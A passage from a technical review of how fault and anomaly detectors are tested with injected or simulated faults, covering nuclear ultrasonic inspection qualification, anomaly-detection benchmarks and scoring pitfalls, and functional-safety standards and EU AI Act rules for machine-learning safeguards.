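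Training on real cracks did not guarantee success either. The network trained on cracks from pipe C missed every crack in pipe D, and vice versa. The network trained on pipe D's cracks recognised the saw cuts in the same pipe, but only 2% and 20% of the flaw images from the two plates. It had probably learned features of the pipe, as bearing classifiers learned to recognise individual bearings.

Changes in procedure harmed detection just as much. A network trained with one type of sound wave flagged nothing in three other specimens when the probe used another type. Changing the beam angle from 45 to 60 or 70 degrees had the same effect, even on the training plate. In a weld between different metals, the network trained on plate A recognised only 7% of the crack images. Its accuracy was still 85%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 89%.

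Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, report similar contrasts from later work for the NRC. A model trained on plate A correctly identified 262 of 270 flaw images from pipe D, but none of 128 from pipe C. The datasets are small, and Sun and colleagues caution that their own results need confirmation. Still, the findings suggest that engineers who implant flaws should record the originals for each probe, angle and type of weld, and from both sides of the weld, because an echo carries the effects of the metal it has crossed.

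### How European qualification works

European nuclear plants qualify an inspection system through a technical justification and practical trials. The justification sets out evidence from physics, modelling and experiments that the system can find the required flaws. The trials then test the system on mock-ups. Inspectors know where the flaws are in open trials but not in blind ones.

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts this process. The justification has to describe the training data, including any implanted or simulated flaws, and show that the data represent both flaws and harmless signals. Physical reasoning can support the use of artificial signals, but ENIQ expects the evidence for the network itself to be mainly experimental. It considers qualification necessary even when the software only double-checks a human analyst,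 because the software's results may influence the analyst.

ENIQ recommends replacing the open and blind trial stages with a single blind one, because there is less operator skill to test separately. Conventional trials concentrate on the flaws that are physically hardest to detect and use physical reasoning to cover easier ones. But a network can also miss a flaw that any inspector would see, so ENIQ suggests treating flaw types that were uncommon in the training data as worst cases too. The pass mark may be 100% detection of flaws at or above the target size, with some smaller flaws included to measure the margin.

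Engineers must freeze the software before qualification so that it stops learning. A second copy may keep learning from new inspections, but the plant cannot use its results until that version has been qualified. This rule prevents the software from gradually learning to accept a fault as normal, as self-adjusting detectors on pumps and pipelines can.

ENIQ also proposes monitoring the false call rate as an early warning. Clean metal is far more common than cracked metal, so unfamiliar data should show up first as extra false calls. But in the NRC's experiments with the wrong probe or beam angle, Sun and colleagues' network often flagged nothing at all, so it missed the flaws while its false calls fell to zero. A plant should investigate an unusual drop as well as a rise, and could regularly run a scan of a known flaw through the system.

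The current edition of ENIQ's general framework, *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), now lists the machine-learning guidance among its recommended practices.

### First use in Sweden and tests in the United States

Swedish rules, quoted in Vattenfall's *PBM 2*, require qualified systems for inspecting reactor vessels and other important components. On 3 June 2025, Vattenfall's Ringhals plant became the first to use machine learning in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Trueflaw and the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had developed the system to inspect the openings in reactor lids. They trained it on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with implanted flaws added.

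The Swedish process kept an open stage and a blind stage. In the blind stage, the software had to find every flaw in the mock-ups before the analysts could see any data. EPRI Journal reports that the software found them all but does not give the number of flaws, so readers cannot calculate a lower bound on the detection rate. At Ringhals, analysts at first reviewed all the data themselves, and within days they were confident that the software was not missing anything. Their review is useful evidence about false alarms and about how well the software agrees with people, but it cannot reveal a crack that both missed.

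In the United States, blind testing developed because inspectors repeatedly missed cracks in reactor piping during the 1980s, and regulators nearly forced plants to shut down. In 1989, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published requirements for qualifying inspectors, procedures and equipment on samples containing flaws. EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) says that EPRI now keeps more than 700 mock-ups for these tests. The machine-learning system is qualified for Ringhals 3 and 4, and three US plants use it to support oversight of inspections.

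PNNL has tested a commercial Trueflaw system for the NRC on welds between different metals. The mock-ups contained mostly thermal fatigue cracks, and the scans followed the same procedure as the system's training data. Elen and colleagues report a detection rate of 92.5% with three misses, which implies it found 37 of 40 flaws. Only 44% of the flaws it reported were real, so it made about 47 false calls. Elen also notes in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. Lowering the alarm threshold alone could have the same effect.

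Elen's next steps include tests with artificially modified flaw data and full probability-of-detection curves. PNNL maintains an NRC-owned library of hundreds of components, many with manufactured defects, and was still evaluating a screening tool in June 2026, according to PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* (2026). Engineers could use the library to test implanting directly by copying the echo of a crack from one component into a clean scan of another, then comparing it with the echo from a real crack of the same size in the second component.

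### What a running plant lacks

Reactor inspection is unusually well suited to this kind of injection. Engineers know how sound travels through steel, so they can calculate where a crack's echo should appear. They can also measure echoes from real cracks with the probe used at the plant. The metal stays still during the scan, and engineers can use crack depth as a scale of severity.

Few of these advantages apply to a pump in service. Subtracting a healthy recording from a faulty one leaves a mixture of the fault, the control system's response to it and any difference in operating conditions. Adding that mixture to another day's data could produce an impossible combination of readings. For many severe failures, there is no recording to copy.

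False alarms are also easier to tolerate in an inspection than in continuous monitoring. The software for reactor lids flagged about 3% of the data in field trials, or roughly 630 feet out of four miles, which analysts could review during a single shutdown. A monitor that flagged 3% of readings taken once a minute would produce about 43 alerts a day per machine.

Some plant faults have a natural scale of severity, so engineers can use a probability-of-detection curve for them without implanting anything. An oil company could withdraw oil at many rates to simulate leaks, record which withdrawals its software detected, and state with 95% confidence the leak rate that the software detects 90% of the time. With 60 withdrawals across several locations and operating conditions, that figure would be far more informative than passing a single-leak test every five years.

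## Anomaly detection benchmarks: choosing a detector on injected anomalies

A plant with too few real faults to measure a detection rate may still have to choose between several detectors. Injected faults could be good enough for making that choice even if the detection rates measured on them are wrong. If detector A catches 95% of injected faults and detector B 80%, but they catch only 60% and 45% of real ones, the rates on injected faults are too high for both detectors but still rank them correctly.

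The evidence from single plants is mixed. The ranking of Blakely's detectors partly carried over from a simulator to a real facility, but the neural network that ranked first on simulated disconnector faults missed every test fault on the real switch. On benchmarks, which are shared collections of recordings with labelled anomalies, choosing the detector that performs best on injected anomalies usually gives a better detector than choosing at random, but often not the best one available.

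### Nine kinds of injected anomaly

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Goswami, Challu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to choose a detector without labelled data. The method copies a recording, injects one anomaly into each copy and checks which candidate detector best finds the injected anomalies. The 19 candidates came from five algorithms, each with three or four settings.

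There were nine kinds of injected anomaly. Some added a spike, extra noise or a steady upward trend, or multiplied a stretch of readings by a constant. Others reversed a stretch, played it at half or double speed, smoothed it, replaced it with a nearly constant value, or applied a small random rescaling and offset. Except for spikes, each anomaly began at the start of one of the signal's natural cycles. Only the injected anomalies were labelled as anomalous. Every other reading counted as normal, although the original recording could contain real anomalies.

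Each kind of injected anomaly gives one ranking of the 19 candidate detectors. Goswami and colleagues also ranked them in two ways that need no injection. The first uses prediction error, assuming that a detector that forecasts or reconstructs a signal well will also detect departures from it. The second ranks detectors higher when their outputs are similar to those of other detectors, assuming that correct outputs resemble one another. Both can mislead, because a detector may also predict the anomalies well, and several bad detectors may make the same mistakes.

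To combine rankings, they gave each detector *N* − *r* points for ranking *r*-th out of *N*, then added up its points across the rankings. They proved that adding rankings makes mistakes less likely if each ranking is better than chance and the rankings' errors are independent. Rankings based on the same recordings probably share some errors, so adding more may help less than the proof implies. They therefore also tried discarding the rankings that disagreed most with the consensus, or keeping only the one that agreed with it most.

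### Comparison with a choice based on labels

The test covered ten datasets with about 280 recordings. For comparison, Goswami and colleagues used the real labels on 20% of each dataset to choose a detector and tested it on the other 80%. The table shows the number of datasets on which each selection method gave a significantly better or worse result.

| Basis of the choice | Better than random choice | Worse than random choice | Worse than the best candidate |
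|---|---|---|---|
| Injected rescaling | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Injected spikes | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Injection ranking closest to consensus | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction error (squared) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement with the nearest other detector | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Real labels on 20% of the data | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Choosing a detector by the injection ranking closest to the consensus was never significantly worse than using the labels, and on one dataset it was better. But the labels were a weak baseline, because nine of the datasets came from a collection of 250 recordings with one anomaly each, so a typical 20% sample held only five or six anomalies. The significance tests also have little power. They appear to compare five random splits of the data, and with five pairs the test reaches the 5% level only if one method does better on every split.

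The injection method also relied partly on real labels. Goswami and colleagues combined only five of the nine injection rankings, chosen because they had agreed best with the labels in a first round. They argue that the same five should work on new data, but a plant could not check this without its own labels. Knowledge of the equipment can guide the choice instead. For example, speed changes worked well as injected anomalies in breathing data because slowed breathing is a common real anomaly.

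### Errors in the benchmarks

A comparison with real anomalies is only as reliable as their labels. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined the most popular benchmarks and recommended abandoning them. In Yahoo's benchmark, a single line of code could pick out the anomalies in 316 of 367 recordings, typically by flagging any unusually large jump between readings. They tuned the line to each recording using the labels, so it is not a working detector. But when anomalies are this obvious, a high score is little evidence of how well a detector would handle subtle ones.

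Wu and Keogh also found labels that looked wrong. In one recording, only one of two nearly identical dropouts is labelled. A record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled events, but they found at least seven more that were equally unusual, including Independence Day. Correctly flagging one of those days would count as a false alarm. In some recordings, more than half of the test data is anomalous. In others, the anomaly tends to come near the end, so a program that always flags the last reading has a good chance of success.

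They built a replacement benchmark and inserted some of the anomalies themselves. In one case, they took force measurements from a person with a limp and replaced one step of the right foot with a step of the weaker left foot. All the data came from real steps, and nine out of ten volunteers could find the substituted step by eye. For natural anomalies, they looked for independent confirmation. For example, an electrocardiogram showed an abnormal heartbeat at the same moment as a subtle change in a pulse signal.

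Nine of Goswami and colleagues' ten datasets came from this replacement collection. Their "real" anomalies therefore include inserted ones, and 100 of the collection's 250 recordings contain added noise or distortion. Goswami and colleagues suspect that this is partly why injected noise worked so well for choosing a detector. The tenth dataset comes from computer servers. Wu and Keogh wanted it abandoned, but Goswami and colleagues found most of its labels accurate.

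### How random alerts can score 0.82

The scoring rule can also distort a ranking. A common score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms),

counted over individual readings. Many studies first apply point adjustment: if a detector flags any reading within an anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as a hit. The idea is reasonable, since one alert may be enough to send someone to the machine.

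Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, of which 100 belong to one fault, and a program flags each reading with a 5% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of the fault's readings is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The next table compares this program with a detector that finds most of the fault.

| | Fault readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | F1 | F1 after adjustment |
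|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alerts | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Real detector | 70 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The random program wins after adjustment because one lucky alert counts as 100 correctly flagged readings, while each false alarm counts only once. Longer faults increase this advantage.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared more than 20 scores on four real detectors and three kinds of random alerts. With ordinary F1, the real detectors averaged 0.690 and the random alerts 0.057. With point adjustment, the averages were 0.842 and 0.433. Requiring a detector to flag a minimum share of each anomaly lowered the random average to 0.077, but this can penalise a detector that gives one clear early warning and then stops. The score used with the Numenta benchmark, which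 rewards early detection, hardly separated the two groups, with averages of 0.297 and 0.293.

Goswami and colleagues used adjusted F1 both to choose detectors and to judge the choice, so some of the agreement may come from the metric's leniency in both steps. They also scored each detector at its best threshold, which a plant can't find without labels. A plant can avoid both problems by setting every detector to the same false alarm rate on baseline data and counting how many injected events each one catches.

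### Detectors written by language models

Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, used injected anomalies to design detectors as well as to choose them. A language model repeatedly edited a short program and received a score for how well each version found anomalies injected into normal data. A search used no real labels, took about an hour and produced roughly 100 versions, and the highest-scoring version became the final detector. The injected anomalies included frozen sensors and cycles of the wrong length. Many stayed within the normal range of values, so a simple limit on values could not score well.

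The detectors written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did very well on real benchmarks. They calculate how a signal's energy is divided among high and low frequencies in a short window, then measure how far that division is from those in normal windows. On a benchmark with 16 groups of recordings, they ranked first in nine groups against nine published detectors. Yang and colleagues found that random alerts do badly on the score used for this ranking. Five of the groups come from collections that Wu and Keogh rejected, but seven of the nine wins were in the other eleven groups.

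Other searches with the same injected anomalies worked less well. On single-sensor recordings, the best detectors from the searches with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra and the smaller MiniMax-2.5 scored far below the Opus detector. On recordings with several sensors, the GPT detector was slightly ahead of the Opus one on the same benchmark and clearly behind on another. So winning a search on injected anomalies did not guarantee a good detector. Comparing how all 100 or so versions in each search scored on injected and real anomalies would test the ranking more directly than comparing only the winners. Berghaus also warns that the detectors may miss kinds of anomaly that the injection program represents poorly.

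*Retrieval Over Training* (2026) still lists injection among the ways to choose a detector without labels. *RAMSeS* (2026) criticises Goswami and colleagues' method for assuming that synthetic anomalies resemble real ones. *MSAD* (2025) avoids that assumption by training a classifier on more than 1,980 labelled recordings to predict which of 12 detectors will suit a new recording. This requires labelled recordings from similar equipment, which a plant with unusual machinery may not have.

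### The same faults on simulated and recorded backgrounds

A detector's results on injected anomalies can depend heavily on the background data. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, October 2026) tested a set of classical detectors, including control charts, on 13 types of injected event. On simulated signals from a tank and a heated vessel, the detectors caught 96.3% of 2,942 events, with 0.22 false alarms an hour on each channel. When Klymenko injected the same types of event into eight recorded channels from a water-circulation rig, the detectors caught 80.8% of 2,040 events, and false alarms rose to 3.6 an hour, or 86 a day, on each channel.

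Detection of stuck sensors fell from 99.6% in the simulations to 62.5%, partly because some sensors report coarse values. The method recognises a stuck sensor by identical readings in a row, and a replayed stretch of data by exact repeats of earlier values. Two of the eight channels report in such coarse steps that healthy readings often repeat, so the software turns these checks off there. But the coarse channels can't explain the whole drop. If the stuck sensors were spread evenly over the channels and the other six had done as well as in the simulations, overall detection would have been at least 75%.

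The recorded signals also changed faster than the simulated ones. Klymenko had set a limit in the software on how quickly the process could plausibly change, and the real background sometimes exceeded it. As a result, the method wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 process shifts it detected to the sensor. Most false alarms came from two fluctuating channels, an accelerometer and the motor current, which each had about ten an hour. The voltage channel had about one every 17 hours.

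The rig's operators had also staged events by adjusting valves and pumps, so Klymenko could compare the method with two simpler ones on real disturbances. The rolling z-score flags a reading more than four standard deviations from the recent average, and the restarted chart accumulates small deviations. The false-alarm figures for the rig are totals for all eight channels, so they can't be compared with the simulated figures, which are for one channel.

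| | Klymenko's method | Rolling z-score | Restarted chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected events detected, simulated signals | 96.3% | 62.4% | 82.0% |
| False alarms per hour, simulated signals | 0.22 | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| Staged events detected, real rig | 32 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 33 of 33 |
| False alarms per hour, real rig | 46 | 11 | 180 |
| Median delay, real rig | 15 s | 35 s | 5 s |

On simulated signals, Klymenko's method beat the z-score on both detections and false alarms. On the rig it was faster, but it gave four times as many false alarms and missed one event. Some of those alarms may be correct, because 80 of the 92 pointed to real changes in level that the dataset does not label. But Klymenko's method also gave more false alarms on a separate recording with no anomalies, at 34 an hour against the z-score's 12. The restarted chart ranked last on false alarms in every test, both simulated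 and on the rig.

Klymenko also proved that some faults cannot be told apart using a single channel. A two-degree rise in a thermometer's reading looks the same whether the tank got warmer or the sensor's error grew. In the Gulf pump study, by contrast, the reading alone determined the label. The method attributed only 2 of the 207 slow sensor drifts it detected to the sensor. With a second channel that measured the rate of change, it got 198 of 213 right.

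### Modelled and recorded sensor faults

The shape of the injected fault can matter as much as the background. Attarha and Förster (2024), in *Sensing the Unknowns*, trained classifiers at the University of Bremen on modelled faults and tested them on recordings from faulty sensors. They had damaged some sensors with heat or soil, and others had simply aged. Their fault model is

faulty reading = offset + scale × true reading + noise.

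Most earlier studies changed one of these three terms at a time. The table shows the share of real readings that a support vector machine labelled correctly.

| Faults used for training | Humidity, degraded | Humidity, contaminated | Temperature | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61.3% | 44.1% | 61.9% | 50.1% |
| Offset only | 70.5% | 79.3% | 38.6% | 81.3% |
| Scale only | 79.3% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 87.6% |
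| All three | 84.4% | 83.4% | 65.7% | 88.6% |
| Recorded faults | 85.3% | 84.8% | 63.1% | 88.9% |

Training on all three changes together worked nearly as well as training on recorded faults. The noise-only classifiers learned nothing useful, since a program that gave every reading the same label would get the same scores. The temperature results are poor throughout, since 65.7% is less than four points above the score from giving every reading the same label.

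Attarha and Förster adjusted the size of the modelled faults and reported the best result for each kind, which a plant without recorded faults could not do. The combined model may also have benefited from having three sizes to adjust instead of one. Each test used only one or two faulty sensors. They also tried a neural network, but its reported accuracy conflicts with its other scores. On the degraded humidity sensors, for instance, 86% accuracy is incompatible with the reported 62% precision and F1 of 0.76.

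### Results by fault type and severity

A severity sweep injects the same fault at different sizes and, like a probability-of-detection curve for cracks, shows where detection begins to fail. An average over those sizes can hide this. In Klymenko's main test, sudden sensor errors were 4 to 10 times the normal noise, and the method nearly always identified the cause. In a separate sweep on the simulated tank, it identified 89% of errors at four times the noise but only 24% at twice.

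*ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) reports results by both fault type and severity. ARGUS is software that monitors the sensor channels of particle-physics experiments. Benslama altered simulated pulses in eight ways and compared expert-written rules with an anomaly detector.

| Injected fault | Expert rules | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dead channel | 54% | 100% |
| Steady noise | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 59% | 88% |
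| Change in gain (amplification) | 62% | 45% |
| Clipped pulses | 0% | 56% |
| Extra pulses | 0% | 30% |
| Reduced light | 0% | 22% |
| Shifted pulses | 0% | 21% |

Overall, the rules caught 33% of the faults and the anomaly detector caught 54%. These averages depend on how many severities Benslama chose for each fault type. Gain changes came in eight severities and dead channels in two, so gain changes count four times as much as dead channels. If each type counted equally, the averages would be 29% and 57%. Neither monitor flagged any of the 80 healthy cases, but 80 cases are only enough to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below about 4%.

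The zeros are more informative than the averages. The rules use only three quantities, and the last four faults change none of them, so the rules would miss these faults at any severity. They would also miss a real fault that left the same quantities unchanged. The percentages above zero are less likely to hold for real faults. Benslama states that they hold only for the injected fault models, and that no synthetic test can set an upper bound on how many unforeseen faults a monitor will miss.

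Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, trained software to name five types of sensor fault and to withhold uncertain diagnoses. On injected faults of those types, 92.1% of its diagnoses were correct, ranging from 63% for scaling errors to almost 100% for noise. They then injected three types it had not been trained on, including stuck readings and simultaneous faults in two sensors. The software still diagnosed one of the original five types in 90–98% of cases.

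### When to trust the ranking

The safest ranking is one that does not depend on how common each fault is. If *w* is the share of real faults of a given type and severity, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which detectors A and B catch them, the difference between their overall detection rates is

*D*(A) − *D*(B) = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

If detector A has a higher detection rate than detector B for every fault type and severity, it also has the higher rate for any mix of those faults. The rates measured on injected faults can all be too high without affecting the choice, as long as A's lead within each type also holds on real faults.

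When different detectors do best on different fault types, which one catches more faults overall depends on the mix of faults. Among only the gain changes and shifted pulses in the ARGUS results, the expert rules catch more if gain changes make up over 55% of the total, and the anomaly detector catches more if they make up less. Plant operators who don't know whether their own share is above or below 55% should run both or choose on other grounds.

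A detector that consistently leads on injected faults can still catch fewer real faults overall, because some real faults are of types that nobody injected. In the worst case for detector A, detector B catches all of these faults and A catches none. If they make up 10% of real faults, A needs a lead of more than 11 percentage points on the injected types to stay ahead overall. If they make up 30%, it needs a lead of about 43 points. Two detectors of the same design are less likely to differ this much on the missing types than a classifier and an anomaly detector are, so injected events are better suited to choosing settings for one method than to choosing between such different methods.

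The comparison should use baseline data from the plant's own sensors, because the ranking of two detectors can change between simulated and recorded signals. A small lead is weak evidence that one detector is better. Dahiya and Gupta's first two methods for identifying the faulty sensor were correct 92.1% and 91.8% of the time, but the 31,500 test groups were drawn from only 217 engine measurements. If the plant has even two or three recorded faults, engineers should keep them out of the selection and test the winning detector on them afterwards. A miss would be a good reason to recheck how they made the injected events.

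## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A detector that performs best in a comparison on injected events may still be unfit to protect people. How much more evidence it needs depends on how the plant uses its alerts. A missed fault can kill people if the plant relies on the detector to shut down a reactor, whereas it leaves the plant about as safe as it was without the detector if the alerts only advise maintenance staff. Safety standards set numerical requirements that reflect this difference, and for the more demanding uses, no plant could show that a detector meets them by counting real faults.

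### Advice, alarm or shutdown

Suppose a plant has a severe fault once every ten years, and its existing safeguards stop nine in ten of these faults from causing an accident. It can expect one accident a century. A detector that lets maintenance staff repair half the faults early would reduce that to one every two centuries. If the plant's safety calculation still assumes one accident a century, it doesn't matter for safety whether staff actually repair half the faults early or only a tenth. But if the plant uses the lower accident rate to justify fewer inspections, it has to prove that the detector lets staff repair half the faults early.

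When an operator must act on the alarm, the display and the operator are part of the safeguard. If the detector catches 95% of faults, the message gets through 99% of the time and the operator responds correctly 90% of the time, the safeguard works in 85% of cases (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90). An automatic shutdown removes the operator and, with a valve that closes 99% of the time, works in 94% of cases. But every false alarm then stops the plant, and stopping and restarting carry risks. The pipeline at Marshall ruptured during a shutdown, and the restarts pumped out more oil.

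### The bands in IEC 61508

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes IEC 61508 as the basic functional safety standard for all kinds of industry. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For a safeguard that rarely has to act, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. The standard divides this probability into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

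The table applies the sample-size formula for tests with no misses to the least demanding end of each band. The last column assumes one severe fault per machine every ten years.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Events needed, with no misses | Wait with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | about 3 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | about 30 years |
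| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 300 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 3,000 years |

The bands apply to the whole safeguard, from sensor to valve. The alarm in the example fails 15% of the time, which is too often even for SIL 1. The automatic shutdown fails 6% of the time, so it reaches SIL 1. It could not reach SIL 2 even with a perfect detector, because the valve alone fails once in 100 demands.

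Conventional SIL 3 systems can be approved without a 300-year wait. Engineers calculate the failure probability of the hardware from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a pressure switch fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. A failed switch stays in place for half a year on average, so the chance that it is broken at a given moment is 0.02 failures per year × 0.5 years, or 1%. Testing it twice as often halves that chance. For conventional software, engineers rely on a written specification, a strict development process and tests against the specification.

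Repeated testing and testing against a specification are both hard to apply to a learned detector. A detector that does not recognise a cracked shaft will miss it every time, and repeating last year's test will not reveal the problem. The detector also has no full specification to test against, because it is built from training data instead.

A plant could generate 2,995 overlays overnight, but it could not claim SIL 3 on that basis. If the detector misses every real fault that the overlays fail to represent, such faults must make up less than 0.1% of all real faults. Showing that directly would take 2,995 real faults, all of which the overlays represent. The plant would therefore still be short of real faults, because it would need them to test the overlays instead of the detector.

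SIL 1 is more realistic. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, lets a plant credit a safeguard in its ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A detector in that system would need to be tested on about 29 events, and the plant would still have to show that those events resemble real faults.

### What TR 5469 allows

The main international text on machine learning in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that the document is a technical report, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The technical report notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and some forbid it.

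TR 5469 classifies AI by its role. The right-hand column below gives the closest match among fault detectors.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can decide automatically | Automatic shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, cannot decide automatically | Diagnostic alarm within the safety system |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | Software that generates test events |
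| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Early warning to maintenance staff |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | Monthly report on pump efficiency |

One of the report's examples of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. An early-warning detector does this when its warning leads staff to repair a pump before the pump's pressure reaches the shutdown limit.

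The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs extra methods such as additional testing, and no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. Deep neural networks are likely to fall into Class II or III, so the same network might be acceptable for one application and not for another. At every level except D, the model may learn only during development. This rules out pump and pipeline detectors that keep recalculating what is normal, unless they are fully separated from the safety function.

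Test data should follow from the hazard analysis. Developers should check that every dangerous scenario they identified has matching data, that the data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, that there are enough data, and that small changes in the input do not change the result. The Gulf pump study would fail the first check, because it injected only high readings and had no data for a pump losing flow.

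TR 5469 explicitly allows developers to add simulated test data where real data lack diversity or coverage, provided they assess the simulator first. They should check whether it suits the purpose, whether its tests can reveal faults, whether its code is correct and whether its output matches real measurements. Physical tests should supply the evidence for that match. It needs checking because a simulation can miss real features, as the disconnector simulation missed a peak in the real motor current.

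The report's chapter on testing sets no minimum number or share of real faults. It tells developers to calculate the amount of test data from the target failure rate and a confidence level, as in the SIL table. It also encourages fault injection, but in functional safety that term often means introducing faults into the safety system itself, for instance by corrupting a number inside a neural network to imitate a memory error. Such a test checks whether a detector tolerates faulty electronics, so passing it doesn't show that the detector can recognise a faulty pump.

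The report describes several designs that protect against the detector's own errors. A conventional backup can take over when a monitor detects that the AI is behaving unsafely, a supervisor can restrict the AI to safe actions, or several models can vote. Any backup helps less if it shares parts with the detector. For example, if a detector and a fixed alarm each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 1% of faults escape both. But if failures of a shared sensor account for 2 of those 10 percentage points, and the other misses are independent, about 2.7% escape both.

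A successor to TR 5469 is in preparation. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a three-part technical specification, a type of document that can set requirements. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on AI within safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. The third part, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Until the series is final, TR 5469 remains the document to use.

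### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or efficiency, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

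McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists two further conditions for infrastructure. The system must help to run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure or a network that supplies electricity, gas, heat or water, and the authorities must have designated its operator as a critical entity. Oil is not on the list, so detectors for an oil pipeline or a petrochemical pump would fall outside this category even in Europe, while one for a grid disconnector could fall within it.

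The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. They do not classify a predictive maintenance tool for a gas pipeline as high-risk, because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 June 2026.

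The boundary is harder to find for power grids. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdown procedures, is high-risk. But the European Commission lists software that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check as an example outside the category. The same program could fit both descriptions. A grid company can make its software's classification clearer by recording which decisions depend on the alerts and which safeguards work without them. By the reasoning in the gas pipeline example, removing an independent alarm could make an ordinary maintenance tool high-risk even if its code stayed the same.

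For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test the system before they sell it, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. None of these articles gives a minimum detection rate or sample size.

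The Act's testing rules do not mention synthetic fault events, though the Act does mention synthetic data as an alternative to using sensitive personal data. A provider can therefore submit injected events but cannot assume that they count as "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards should eventually help, since following them gives a presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had been published, covering quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

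Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the standards were delayed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists the old and new dates.

| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate list, so most of the Act's high-risk rules will not apply directly to a detector built into a machine as a safety component. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation.

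### Guidance for control rooms

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The document is advisory and covers machine learning at every level from a single sensor to a whole site.

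CISA and its partners warn of several problems that a one-time test on injected events would miss. A model can become less accurate when the plant changes its production process. False alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. Operators who rely on the software may overlook a danger that it misses, and over time they may forget how to run the equipment without it. CISA and its partners recommend continuous testing, human oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

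Industry-specific rules address artificial events more directly. API 1130 calls for performance tests of pipeline leak-detection software, the US aviation regulator accepts seeded faults as direct evidence, and ENIQ recommends blind trials on mock-ups containing deliberate flaws.

### The AMLAS method

A plant still has to combine its evidence into one argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, describes a process for producing evidence about a machine-learning component and provides templates for arranging it in an assurance case.

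AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside the development of the model:

1. Define the component's role in the wider system and the hazards it affects.
2. Turn the system's safety needs into requirements for the model.
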